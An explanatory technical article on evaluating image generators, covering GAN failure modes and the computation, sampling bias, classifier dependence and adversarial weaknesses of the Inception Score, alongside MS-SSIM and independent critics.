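# Evaluating image generators with several scores: Inception Score, multi-scale structural similarity and independent critics

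## What can go wrong with an image generator, and why one number may not show it

An image generator is a model that learns from a collection of real pictures and then produces new ones of the same kind, such as new faces after training on faces. Evaluating it means judging how closely its output, taken as a whole, resembles the real pictures. This is harder than grading a classifier (a model that assigns labels to pictures) because a new picture has no correct answer to compare it with, so researchers have proposed many indirect measures. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) reviewed more than 24 quantitative measures and found no consensus on which was best.

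One response, dating from 2017, is to report several scores, because image generators can fail in different ways. The Inception Score is used to assess visual quality, multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM) to assess diversity, and an independent critic to detect overfitting.

### Generators and the adversarial game

The generators discussed here are neural networks. A generator G takes a list of random numbers z, called the noise, and produces an image G(z). New noise gives a new image, and some images come out more often than others, so G defines a probability distribution over images. Training should bring this distribution close to the distribution the real images come from.

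Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed doing this with the help of a second network, the discriminator D, which takes in an image and puts out the probability that the image is real. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols, the two networks pull in opposite directions on the quantity

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

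where the first average runs over real images x and the second over noise z. Updates to D raise this quantity, by pushing D's output up on real images and down on generated ones. Updates to G lower it, by changing the generated images so that D's output on them goes up. The pair is a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. Actual networks have limited capacity, and training alternates small updates to the generator and the discriminator, which may cycle without converging. The game also doesn't provide a score for the finished generator, because an output of ½ may mean either that the generated images are excellent or that the discriminator is weak.

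### Why there is no likelihood to check

Researchers usually divide their real images into three sets. The generator learns from the training set. The other two sets are held-out data, which the generator never sees in training. Researchers use the validation set to compare settings and make other choices during development, and they keep the test set for the final measurement. A model is overfitting if it fits its training images better than new images from the same source.

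Researchers can use held-out data to check many statistical models for overfitting. They compute the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to real data, and usually report its logarithm, averaged over images. If the log-likelihood is high on the training set and much lower on the test set, the model has overfitted. A GAN can't be checked this way because it produces samples but provides no way to compute the probability of a given image.

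The 2014 paper used a stand-in, the Parzen window estimate, which places a small bell-shaped bump of probability around each generated image and measures how much probability the bumps give to the test images. The paper warned that this method does badly in high dimensions. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed how badly, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Real training images scored 243, while a crude model that only replayed 10,000 cluster averages of the training digits scored 313. Because the estimate ranked averaged digits above real ones, it is of little use for ranking generators.

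Theis and colleagues argued that even the true likelihood, if we could compute it, would not be enough to judge an image generator, because a generator can do well on likelihood, sample appearance or usefulness for a task and still do badly on the others. They gave examples simple enough to check by hand.

A lookup table that stores the training images and replays them with imperceptible noise produces samples that look perfect. But its likelihood on test images is very low, because it puts almost all its probability on the images it has stored.

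A mixture that draws from an excellent model p 1% of the time and from a white-noise model q 99% of the time produces nearly all noise. Yet the probability of any image under the mixture is at least 0.01 times its probability under p, so the log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Differences between models on images of 32 × 32 pixels can run into the thousands of nats, so a loss of 4.61 is easy to miss. The mixture can also label a real image, or fill in a missing part of one, about as well as p alone. The real image is so much more probable under p than under q that, once it is given, practically all the weight shifts to p.

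These cases are constructed, but trained generators can also fail. In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained the same architecture on faces twice, once to maximise likelihood and once as a GAN. The network was invertible, so they could compute exact probabilities. The GAN version drew more coherent faces. The likelihood version needed 4.27 bits per colour value to encode the validation images, while the GAN version needed more than 8, the number required by a model that treats all values as equally probable. All 19,867 validation images received low probability, so a few unusual photographs can't explain the result. The GAN-trained network had concentrated its distribution in a region of almost no volume, and real faces lay outside it.

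That makes likelihood less useful for detecting copying, the one purpose it seemed well suited to. In this experiment the GAN's likelihood was about equally poor on training and validation images, so the poor score did not indicate that the GAN had memorised its training images. *Flow-GAN* (2017) also reports poor likelihoods alongside great samples, without memorised data.

### Five ways to fail

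The most obvious failure is that the images look wrong. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) shows GAN samples with these problems, including animals with the wrong number of body parts, objects that are too flat, and a cow that is partly four-legged and partly two-legged.

A generator can also leave out whole classes of image. To count the missing classes, researchers stacked three MNIST digits in the red, green and blue channels of one picture, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. *VEEGAN* (2017) reports that DCGAN, a widely used GAN design, produced only 99 of them. The count depends heavily on the networks used. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues drew 25,600 samples from each of several deliberately small GANs. Ordinary training covered about 31 combinations on average with a very small discriminator and about 628 with one twice that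 size. Models of reasonable size covered all 1,000.

Within-class collapse, in which every class is present but each contains little variety, is harder to spot. Goodfellow described batches of samples with "different views of the same dog", and thought that this kind of partial collapse was common and complete collapse was rare. Missing classes and within-class collapse are both forms of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image, or near-copies of one image, although the real data are varied.

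The opposite error is to spread beyond the real data. In a toy problem, Theis and colleagues fitted a single round bell curve to data with several clusters. Maximising likelihood stretched the curve over all the clusters and the empty space between them, while two other training criteria placed it on one cluster and missed the rest. The same model can therefore fail in either direction on the same data, depending on the training criterion. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, found settings at which a GAN trained on faces produced pictures that did not look like faces and differed from one another more than real faces do. Those pictures were poor too, so this failure overlaps with the first. Spreading also adds false variety, which a naive measure of diversity would count in the generator's favour.

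The last failure is memorisation, where the generator reproduces training examples instead of making new ones. The lookup table is the extreme case. In 2015 few people expected GANs to memorise. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), which introduced DCGAN, called it possible in theory but unlikely with small training steps. The usual check was to print each sample beside the training image nearest to it, measured pixel by pixel. Theis and colleagues showed that this catches only the most obvious copying. In one of their examples, shifting a picture by two pixels changed which training image was nearest, so a generator that stored slightly shifted copies would pass the check.

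Looking at samples can reveal the first failure but is a bad test for most of the others. A person who sees 64 samples cannot notice that 900 of 1,000 classes are missing. Metz and colleagues add that dropping classes tends to make samples look better, because the generator can use all its capacity on the most common and typical images. They trained four versions of a GAN on small photographs and saw no obvious difference in visual quality. Then they searched each generator's noise inputs for the output closest to each of a set of training images. The version with ordinary training gave the best match for 0.63% of the images, and the version that applied their anti-collapse method most heavily gave the best match for 61.09%. Borji likewise notes that a generator that memorises, or that covers only a little of the data, may do very well in tests where people try to tell generated pictures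 from real ones.

This is also why a single score may not show what went wrong. Mode collapse lowers variety and spreading raises it, so an increase in variety can be an improvement or a defect. A generator that reproduces its whole training set has sharp images and exactly the right variety, so it would do perfectly on any score based only on sharpness and variety. A single distance between generated and held-out images might change with several of these failures, but a researcher could not tell from the number alone which one had occurred.

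### Three scores side by side

In June 2017, Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described the three scores together in *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks*. The Inception Score is high when a trained classifier is confident about each generated image and its predictions across the set are spread over many classes. MS-SSIM measures how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and structure at several resolutions, so a low average over many pairs indicates a varied set. The independent critic, which Danihelka and colleagues had published a month earlier, is a network that researchers train only for evaluation, to separate held-out real images from generated ones. Rosca and colleagues concluded that the measures "are complementary and assess different failure modes".

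In October Fedus and colleagues wrote more bluntly that "there is no single metric that can evaluate the performance of GANs". They used the Inception Score to measure visual appeal, MS-SSIM to measure diversity, and the critic to assess overfitting and sample quality. The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it might seem, because three researchers worked on both and the later paper reuses some of the earlier one's results. Evaluation also wasn't the main subject of either paper, since one introduced a new kind of GAN and the other was about what makes GAN training work.

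A few model names recur in these experiments:

- The **non-saturating GAN** is the baseline. Its generator updates raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))), which gives a stronger training signal early on, when the discriminator easily rejects every sample. Here it runs on the DCGAN design, and the results go by either name.
- **WGAN-GP** replaces the discriminator with a critic that outputs any number instead of a probability. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, and a "gradient penalty" limits how steeply its output can change. This critic takes part in training, unlike the independent one.
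- **DRAGAN-NS** is the non-saturating GAN with a similar penalty, which applies close to the real images.
- **α-GAN**, the model that Rosca and colleagues introduced, also makes the generator reconstruct training images from compressed codes, so that leaving out some kinds of image becomes costly.

Both papers trained their models on the same three datasets, but they did not apply every score to each.

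| Dataset | Content | Image size | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color MNIST | handwritten digits, each in one random colour | 28 × 28 | critic |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs in ten classes | 32 × 32 | Inception Score, critic |
| CelebA | over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces | 64 × 64 | MS-SSIM, critic |

A fourth dataset, ImageNet, is a large collection of labelled photographs. It is used indirectly, to train the classifier behind the standard Inception Score. No dataset received all three scores, so for a method such as WGAN-GP, the Inception Score and the diversity score in these papers come from two separately trained generators, one that produces small photographs and one that produces faces.

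## How the Inception Score is computed and what it rewards

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the Inception Score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) as an automatic substitute for human judges. They had been paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell real images from generated ones. The workers' accuracy depended on the task setup and their motivation, and it changed drastically when they got feedback on their mistakes, because they learned which flaws to look for. An image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, and its predictions give some indication of whether an image contains a recognisable object and whether a set of images is varied.

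### The calculation

The classifier is usually Inception v3, a neural network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to recognise 1,000 classes of object. For an image x, it outputs a list of 1,000 probabilities, one for each class y, written p(y|x).

The score uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution p is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when K classes are equally probable. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q:

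KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

It is 0 when p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

The calculation then has four steps:

1. Generate a large set of images and run the classifier on each one to get p(y|x).
2. Average these predictions over all the images. The result, p(y), is the marginal, which describes how the set as a whole is spread over the classes.
3. For each image, compute the KL divergence of its own prediction from the marginal.
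4. Average the divergences and take the exponential.

In one line, with the average E running over generated images x:

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

Salimans and colleagues took the exponential only to make the values easier to compare. None of the steps uses the generator's training images.

An image adds most to the average when the classifier is sure of its class and few other images belong to that class. If the classifier is certain that an image shows class c, the image's divergence is ln(1/p(c)). This is about 4.61 if c makes up 1% of the set and 0.69 if c makes up half.

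### A difference between two entropies

The logarithm of the score has a simpler form. Writing out the KL divergence and splitting the logarithm of the fraction gives

ln IS = E[ Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) ] − E[ Σ p(y|x) ln p(y) ]

The expression before the minus sign is the average entropy of the individual predictions with its sign reversed, or −H(y|x). In the expression after it, ln p(y) is the same for every image, so averaging over images simply turns p(y|x) into p(y). What remains is −Σ p(y) ln p(y), the entropy of the marginal. Therefore

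ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

Barratt and Sharma (2018) point out in *A Note on the Inception Score* that this difference is the mutual information between the image and its predicted label. Suppose someone has to guess the label that the classifier will give to a generated image. Their uncertainty is H(y) before they see the image and, on average, H(y|x) afterward. The log of the score is the average amount of uncertainty that seeing the image removes.

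The score ranges from 1 to K, where K is the number of classes in the classifier. It cannot exceed K because H(y) is at most ln K and H(y|x) cannot be negative. It cannot fall below 1 because a KL divergence is never negative. To reach K, the classifier must be certain about every image and the images must be spread evenly over all K classes. The score is 1 when the classifier makes the same prediction for every image. With Inception v3's 1,000 classes, the range is 1 to 1,000, although Barratt and Sharma found that the most common code used a version of the network with 1,008 outputs.

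The score can be read as an effective number of classes. A generator scores 5 if it draws five classes equally often and the classifier assigns each image to one class with full confidence. A generator that covers ten classes equally also scores 5 if the classifier splits its probability evenly between two classes for every image, because ln 10 − ln 2 = ln 5. A researcher therefore can't tell from the score alone whether classes are missing or images are unclear.

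These are the classifier's classes, and they need not match those of the dataset. Real CIFAR-10 images come from ten classes but scored 11.24 in the 2016 experiments. A score above ten is possible because the classifier has finer categories, such as separate breeds of dog. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 232.2 for 50,000 real ImageNet validation images. A generator designed to build up each image over 50 steps scored 288.5 when it used all its steps and 2.0 when it was made to finish in one step, which produced no sensible images. A score near 1 is thus a reliable sign of trouble, but a score above that of real photographs does not mean that the images are more realistic.

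### A two-class example

Suppose the classifier has only two classes, cat and dog. For half of the generated images it predicts (0.9, 0.1), and for the other half (0.1, 0.9). The marginal is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy ln 2 = 0.693. Each individual prediction has entropy −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. The score is exp(0.693 − 0.325) = exp(0.368), or about 1.44 out of a possible 2.

Changing the predictions shows how the two entropies interact:

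| Predictions | Entropy of the marginal | Average entropy of a prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 1.44 |
| 90% (0.9, 0.1), 10% (0.1, 0.9) | 0.471 | 0.325 | 1.16 |
| All (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.00 |
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.00 |

If every prediction is (0.9, 0.1), the score is at its minimum even though the classifier is fairly confident about every image, because all the images look like cats. The score is also at its minimum if every prediction is (0.5, 0.5). The marginal is then perfectly even, but the classifier doesn't favor either class for any image. A generator gets credit only when the classifier's predictions are both confident for individual images and spread across the classes.

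### Estimating the score from a sample

A generator can produce any number of images, so researchers estimate the score from a sample. Salimans and colleagues advised using a large sample, such as 50,000 images, because the score partly measures diversity. Researchers usually split the 50,000 images into ten groups of 5,000, compute each group's score using its own marginal, and report the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores. TorchMetrics, a software library of evaluation measures, also uses ten random groups by default in its *Inception Score* implementation.

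The number of groups affects the result. Barratt and Sharma kept the number of images at 50,000 and changed only the grouping:

| Groups | Images per group | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 9.91 | 0 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 9.87 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 9.81 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 9.67 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 500 | 9.45 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 250 | 9.09 | 0.50 |

Small groups score lower because the same images supply both the predictions and the marginal. In a group of one image, the marginal is that image's own prediction, so the divergence is 0 and the score is 1, however good the image is. More generally, a group of n images can score at most n.

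Chong and Forsyth (2019) worked out the size of the effect in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. Random errors in the average entropy of the individual predictions cancel out over many samples. Random errors in the marginal, however, lower its entropy on average, because entropy is a concave function (its curve bends downwards). The resulting shortfall is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of images. The table above fits this well. Compared with the single large group, the shortfall is 0.05 for groups of 5,000, 0.10 for groups of 2,500 and 0.46 for groups of 500.

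The constant of proportionality depends on the generator, so using the same N for two generators does not make the comparison fair. Chong and Forsyth recommend computing the score at several sample sizes, plotting it against 1/N and extending the line to 1/N = 0, the value for infinitely many images. They conclude that nobody should compare generators by their scores at a fixed N. That seems too strict for small photographs, where a shortfall of 0.05 can't explain a difference of a whole point. The shortfall is more of a concern for ImageNet generators, because 5,000 images spread over 1,000 classes leave only about five per class to estimate the marginal.

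How the images are assigned to groups can matter even more than the size of the groups. Barratt and Sharma obtained only 63.7, with a standard deviation of 7.9, for 50,000 real ImageNet validation images, whereas Yang and colleagues later obtained 232.2. Differences in software and image size may explain part of the gap, and so may the order of the images. The validation set has 50 images per class, so a group of 5,000 taken in class order would contain only 100 classes and would be unlikely to score much above 100. Random grouping avoids this problem, as does Barratt and Sharma's proposal to compute one marginal from all the images and report the average divergence without the exponential.

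The standard deviation usually reported with the Inception Score measures how much the score varies between groups of images from one trained generator. It does not include the variation from retraining the generator from a different random start, so two methods can differ by several of these standard deviations without one being reliably better.

### Quality or variety?

Researchers disagree about what the score measures. Rosca et al. and Fedus et al. used it to measure visual quality, but *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) argues that it mainly measures diversity. Part of the evidence is a simulation with artificial data points, each of which belongs with certainty to its own class. The simulation deleted points at random, 1,000 times for each number of deletions, and the average divergence generally rose with the number of classes that remained. Because the points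 did not differ in quality, the rise came from diversity alone.

They also looked at the classifier's predictions for real CIFAR-10 photographs. The average entropy was 2.14 for trucks and 3.80 for birds, so the classifier's confidence depends on a picture's subject as well as on how well it is drawn. They found no evidence that the score measures quality directly, and suggested that it may appear to do so because varied generators also tend to produce better images.

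Both readings are consistent with the formula. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026), which still reports the score alongside newer measures, describes it more literally, as a measure of image confidence and class variety. Calling it a measure of visual quality assumes that the classifier is more confident about images that look better to people. This assumption doesn't follow from the formula, so it has to be tested against human judgments.

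### The human evidence from 2016

Salimans and colleagues ran such a test on CIFAR-10. Mechanical Turk workers sorted real images from generated ones correctly 78.7% of the time. The Inception Score belongs to a set of images, but single images can be ranked by their own divergence from the marginal. When the researchers kept only the 1% of generated images with the highest scores, the workers' accuracy fell to 71.4%, so the images that the score favoured were somewhat harder to recognise as fake.

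A drop of 7.3 percentage points is modest, given that the filter discarded 99% of the images and that guessing would be right about half the time. The paper does not give the number of CIFAR-10 votes, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop could be chance. The workers were also less accurate than the researchers, who could sort the images with more than 95% accuracy and suspected that the workers were unfamiliar with CIFAR-10 or unmotivated.

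The test also covers only part of what people use the score for. It compared the best-scoring images with the general output, so it doesn't show whether people prefer a generator that scores 8.1 to one that scores 7.9. It couldn't test the score as a measure of variety, because workers judged whether images looked real, and a generator that produced one convincing image over and over could do well on that.

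The comparison between whole generators comes from a different experiment, in which Salimans and colleagues removed their training techniques one at a time and scored 50,000 images from each resulting model:

| Source of the images | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images | 11.24 |
| GAN with nearly all the new techniques | 8.09 |
| Without label smoothing (softened real/fake targets for the discriminator) | 6.83 |
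| Without class labels in training | 4.36 |
| Without minibatch features | 3.87 |

Minibatch features let the discriminator compare the images in a batch, which makes it easier to catch a generator that repeats itself. Removing them caused the largest drop in score, and the paper reports that every model that had even partly collapsed scored relatively low. This fits the formula, which gives a lower score when a generator loses whole classes because the entropy of the marginal falls. Whether the ranking reflects how good the images look is less clear. The paper states that the score correlates highly with human judgement but gives no correlation coefficient, and for these models it relies on the researchers' own opinion of the samples, formed while they knew which model had produced each one.

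The large effect of class labels also has more than one explanation. Salimans and colleagues suggested that people are especially sensitive to the features that reveal what an object is, so training the discriminator to recognise classes leads to images that people find better. They described the Inception Score as a measure of "objectness". But this training also pushes the generator to make images that are easy to classify, which could raise the score whether or not people would notice an improvement.

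Later work gives reason to doubt that the 2016 result holds beyond small photographs. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) tested 17 measures and found that no common measure based on the Inception network's features correlated strongly with human judgements, except on CIFAR-10. The finding is about Inception-based measures in general, not this score in particular, but it suggests that CIFAR-10, where Salimans and colleagues checked the score against the workers' judgements, was an unusually favourable choice.

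Salimans and colleagues, who introduced the Inception Score, recommended it only as "a rough guide" to models trained by some independent criterion. Its formula is close to the training objective of CatGAN, an earlier kind of GAN, but they had less success with such an objective for training than for evaluation. They warned that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier labels confidently for reasons that have little to do with what a person sees. Ten years later, Yang and colleagues saw something similar when they deliberately over-optimised a generator on Inception-based measures. Its Inception Score rose from 254.6 to 660, while its images developed visible artefacts and unnatural colours.

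## What the Inception Score misses

The Inception Score depends only on the labels that one classifier gives to a set of generated images. The formula leaves out real images, differences between images with the same label, and the generator's training set, so a bad generator can score well in several ways. The score is also less accurate when the classifier is poorly suited to the images.

### No comparison with real images

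Barratt and Sharma give an example in which a perfect generator scores worse than a bad one. The data are single numbers from two equally common classes. Each class follows a bell curve with variance 2, the first centered at −1 and the second at 1. The curves overlap so much that even the best possible classifier often assigns both classes substantial probability. For a number x, it gives the second class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.5 at zero and comes close to 0 or 1 only when x is far from zero.

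A generator that reproduced this distribution exactly would score about 1.22 out of a possible 2. A generator that spread its numbers evenly between −100 and 100 would score about 1.97, even though 95% of them would be more than 5 away from zero, where real data almost never occur. The best score would go to a generator that produced only plus and minus infinity, in equal shares. In this example, the score rises when a generator spreads beyond the real data, which is one of the ways a generator can fail.

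The score also doesn't account for how common each class is in the real data. As *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* points out, the entropy of the marginal is highest when all classes are equally common, even if they aren't equally common in the real data. Suppose 90% of the real images are cats, 10% are dogs, and the classifier is always certain. A generator that matches these proportions scores 1.38, while one that draws equal numbers of cats and dogs scores 2.

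### One image can stand for a whole class

The Inception Score depends only on the class probabilities that the classifier assigns to each image. Two different dogs with the same probabilities affect the score in the same way as one dog shown twice. As Rosca and colleagues noted, a generator with a single image for each class therefore gets the same score as one that captures the variety within each class. A generator with only 1,000 fixed pictures would reach the maximum score of 1,000 if the classifier recognised each picture with certainty as a different class.

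*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* includes a milder case. On CIFAR-10, a GAN with an auxiliary classifier had an Inception Score of 7.41, and an ordinary GAN had 7.04. But in one of the ten classes, the first GAN's images had an average MS-SSIM of 0.61, which the paper treats as a sign of obvious within-class collapse. The three other models in the MS-SSIM comparison never exceeded 0.39 in any class. Their Inception Scores were also higher, between 8.56 and 8.83, so the score ranked the collapsed model below them, but nobody could have told from 7.41 alone that one class had collapsed.

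The score misses less when the classifier has finer categories. Because an ImageNet classifier distinguishes breeds of dog, a CIFAR-10 generator that draws only one breed loses some of its score. The score would not fall if the classifier were trained on CIFAR-10's own ten classes. The paper suggests that this is why an ImageNet classifier could be a good choice for CIFAR-10, although its classes don't match the dataset's.

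### Different classifiers give different rankings

Rosca and colleagues tested how much the choice of classifier affects the score. They trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with many settings and scored each run twice, once with the standard ImageNet classifier and once with a classifier they had trained on CIFAR-10. Their classifier had an error rate of 5.5%. Real test images scored 11.25 with the ImageNet classifier and 9.18, out of a possible 10, with the CIFAR-10 classifier.

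Of all the runs, 15% ranked in the top half with the ImageNet classifier but in the bottom half with the CIFAR-10 classifier. About as many must have done the reverse, because both top halves contain the same number of runs. The two rankings therefore placed roughly 30% of the runs in different halves, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. α-GAN scored best with the ImageNet classifier, and WGAN-GP scored best with the CIFAR-10 classifier. The standard version, which uses the ImageNet classifier, thus gave the best score to Rosca and colleagues' own model, but they still warned that using it on CIFAR-10 "can lead to erroneous conclusions".

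Barratt and Sharma measured how uncertain the ImageNet classifier is about these small photographs, using the average entropy of its predictions in bits, on a scale from 0 to about 10. The average was 1.97 for ImageNet validation images, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 images and 6.51 for random noise, so the value for real CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to that for noise than to that for ImageNet photographs. The ten labels the classifier favoured most for CIFAR-10 included moving van and airliner, which make sense, but also milk can and threshing machine.

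Even classifiers trained for the same task can disagree. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with three networks that were about equally accurate on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score of the CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v2 (TensorFlow) | 75.6% | 11.24 |
| Inception v3 (Keras) | 77.7% | 10.85 |
| Inception v3 (PyTorch) | 77.2% | 9.74 |

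The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.50 points. The seven published CIFAR-10 results listed in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, including its own, span only 1.19 points, from 7.72 to 8.91. A difference between two papers' scores may come entirely from their software, so comparisons are safer when every generator is scored with the same network. The problem is smaller for ImageNet images, where scores from the two Inception v3 networks differed by 3.5% instead of 11.5%.

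*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) evaluates two ImageNet generators with different versions of the Inception network. It therefore compares scores only between settings of the same generator, and does not treat the difference between the two generators' scores as evidence that either is better.

The mismatch is greater for images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested measures of this general kind on brain scans. Many widely used measures correlated poorly with how useful the generated scans were for segmentation, where a second network outlines structures in the scan. Nearly all the measures were also insensitive to small anatomical changes, such as a distorted tumour boundary.

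### Variety or confidence?

*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* claims that the Inception Score, when computed with an ImageNet classifier, mainly measures diversity. The claim rests partly on how the two entropies in the formula behave. On the usual reading, the entropy of the marginal should rise during training as the generator covers more classes, and the average entropy of a prediction should fall as the images get clearer. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, however, the entropy of the marginal usually fell, probably because the classifier spreads its predictions for poor early images over many classes, which makes the marginal look varied. Neither entropy is then a reliable guide on its own, but their difference still shows how much the predictions vary from image to image, and the paper takes this as a measure of diversity.

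The paper proposes a supplement, the AM Score, which uses a classifier trained on the same dataset as the generator:

AM Score = KL( p_train(y) ‖ p(y) ) + E[ H(p(y|x)) ]

The first term compares the generated class proportions with those of the training data, and the second penalises unclear images. Lower scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. With the CIFAR-10 classifier, 99.6% of the real photographs had an entropy below 0.05, so an unclear image is easy to detect.

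The AM Score doesn't solve the problem of within-class collapse. The paper compares versions of its own model trained with fixed class labels and with labels that could change during training. The Inception Score was better with changing labels (8.83 against 8.35), while the AM Score, for which lower is better, was better with fixed labels (0.05 against 0.08). The paper suggests that fixed labels caused a slight within-class collapse, which tends to improve individual images.

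*Rebooting ACGAN* (2021) cites studies that found the opposite, that the Inception Score was better at measuring how good the images look. Both views may be right for different generators. Many ImageNet generators take a class label as input, and researchers often request 50 images of each class. As long as the images match their labels, the marginal is almost even, however little the images vary within a class. The score then depends mostly on the classifier's confidence. Results for real photographs are consistent with this explanation. With a perfectly even marginal, an average entropy of 1.97 bits gives a score of 1,000/2^1.97, or about 255, not far from the 232.2 that Yang and colleagues measured for real validation images.

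### Raising the score without improving the images

Salimans and colleagues warned that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples. Barratt and Sharma did this on purpose and reached near-perfect scores. They took an image, picked a class, and calculated how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's probability for that class. Then they nudged every pixel in the direction that raised the probability, and repeated the step many times. They cycled through all 1,000 classes from one image to the next so that the marginal class distribution would be even.

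This procedure produced images that scored 900.15 when it started from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, although the altered images looked no more natural than the originals. Images it produced from random noise scored 986.10.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, showed that manipulating images can either lower or raise the Inception Score. They altered real photographs to make the classifier less certain, changing no pixel value by more than 0.01, which is too little to see. They also optimised noise images so that the classifier confidently assigned each one to a randomly chosen class.

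| Images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.54 | 250.74 |
| Real photographs with invisible changes | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Optimised noise | 94.87 | 136.82 |

At CIFAR-10's resolution, noise deliberately designed to raise the Inception Score scored about eight times as high as real photographs. A generator trained in the ordinary way has no access to the scoring classifier, so these experiments show how badly the score can fail in the worst case rather than how far off it usually is.

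Researchers also often use the score to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep or which network design to publish. Barratt and Sharma argue that this indirectly optimises the score, even if unintentionally, and so favours generators whose images resemble adversarial examples. They expected the effect to become significant only if the field kept doing this for a long time.

### Copied training images

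The Inception Score is calculated without the training set, so it doesn't penalize a generator for reproducing its training images. Barratt and Sharma therefore asked researchers to report a separate check for overfitting alongside the score.

On ImageNet, copying training images can even raise a generator's score. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) reports that, at 256 × 256 pixels, real training images score 377 and real validation images score 234, because the Inception classifier was trained on the same training images and is more confident about them. CIFAR-10 shows no such gap, because the classifier was not trained on either part of that dataset. CIFAR-10 training images scored 11.24 in Barratt and Sharma's test, and test images scored 11.25 in Rosca and colleagues' experiments.

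### How guidance raises the score

The difference between a confident label and a realistic image matters in practice because of guidance, a technique that steers a generator toward images that clearly belong to the requested class. Researchers use guidance mainly with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step.

In the original version, a separate classifier examines the unfinished image at each step. The sampling procedure then shifts the image in the direction that makes the requested class c more probable. As Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, explain, the finished images come approximately from the distribution

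p̃(x|c) ∝ p(x|c) · p(c|x)^w

Here p(x|c) is the generator's unguided distribution for the class, p(c|x) is the classifier's probability for the requested label, and w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 0, guidance has no effect. At w = 1, it triples the probability of an image with a label probability of 0.9 relative to an image with a label probability of 0.3. At w = 4, it multiplies that relative probability by 81.

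Guidance thus makes confidently labelled images more common, and Ho and Salimans note that the Inception Score rewards such images "by design". Salimans was also the lead author of the paper that introduced the score. Guidance also reduces variety within each class, because the output concentrates on the most recognisable examples. The score does not measure this loss, so it rises with the gain in confidence as long as the classes stay evenly represented.

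Ho and Salimans also raised the question of whether guidance improved classifier-based scores simply by fooling classifiers, as an adversarial attack does. To find out, they removed the classifier. In their classifier-free version, the generator predicts the noise in the unfinished image twice, once with the class label and once without it. The sampling procedure combines the predictions as

(1 + w) · ε(x, c) − w · ε(x)

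where ε(x, c) is the prediction with the label and ε(x) the one without. This exaggerates whatever difference the label makes. The result was a similar trade-off between sample quality and diversity, so guidance does not need to attack a classifier to raise the score.

Li and Jiao (2025) proved in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* that guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the true probability that image x belongs to the requested class c. The worst images dominate this average, since an image with a probability of 0.01 contributes 100 and one with a probability of 0.5 contributes only 2. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every image improves, and in a check on 20,000 ImageNet samples with Inception v3 as the classifier, some images became less recognisable at every guidance strength below 10. The theorem also doesn't strictly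 guarantee a higher Inception Score, which uses logarithms instead of reciprocals, but Li and Jiao consider the two quantities conceptually aligned.

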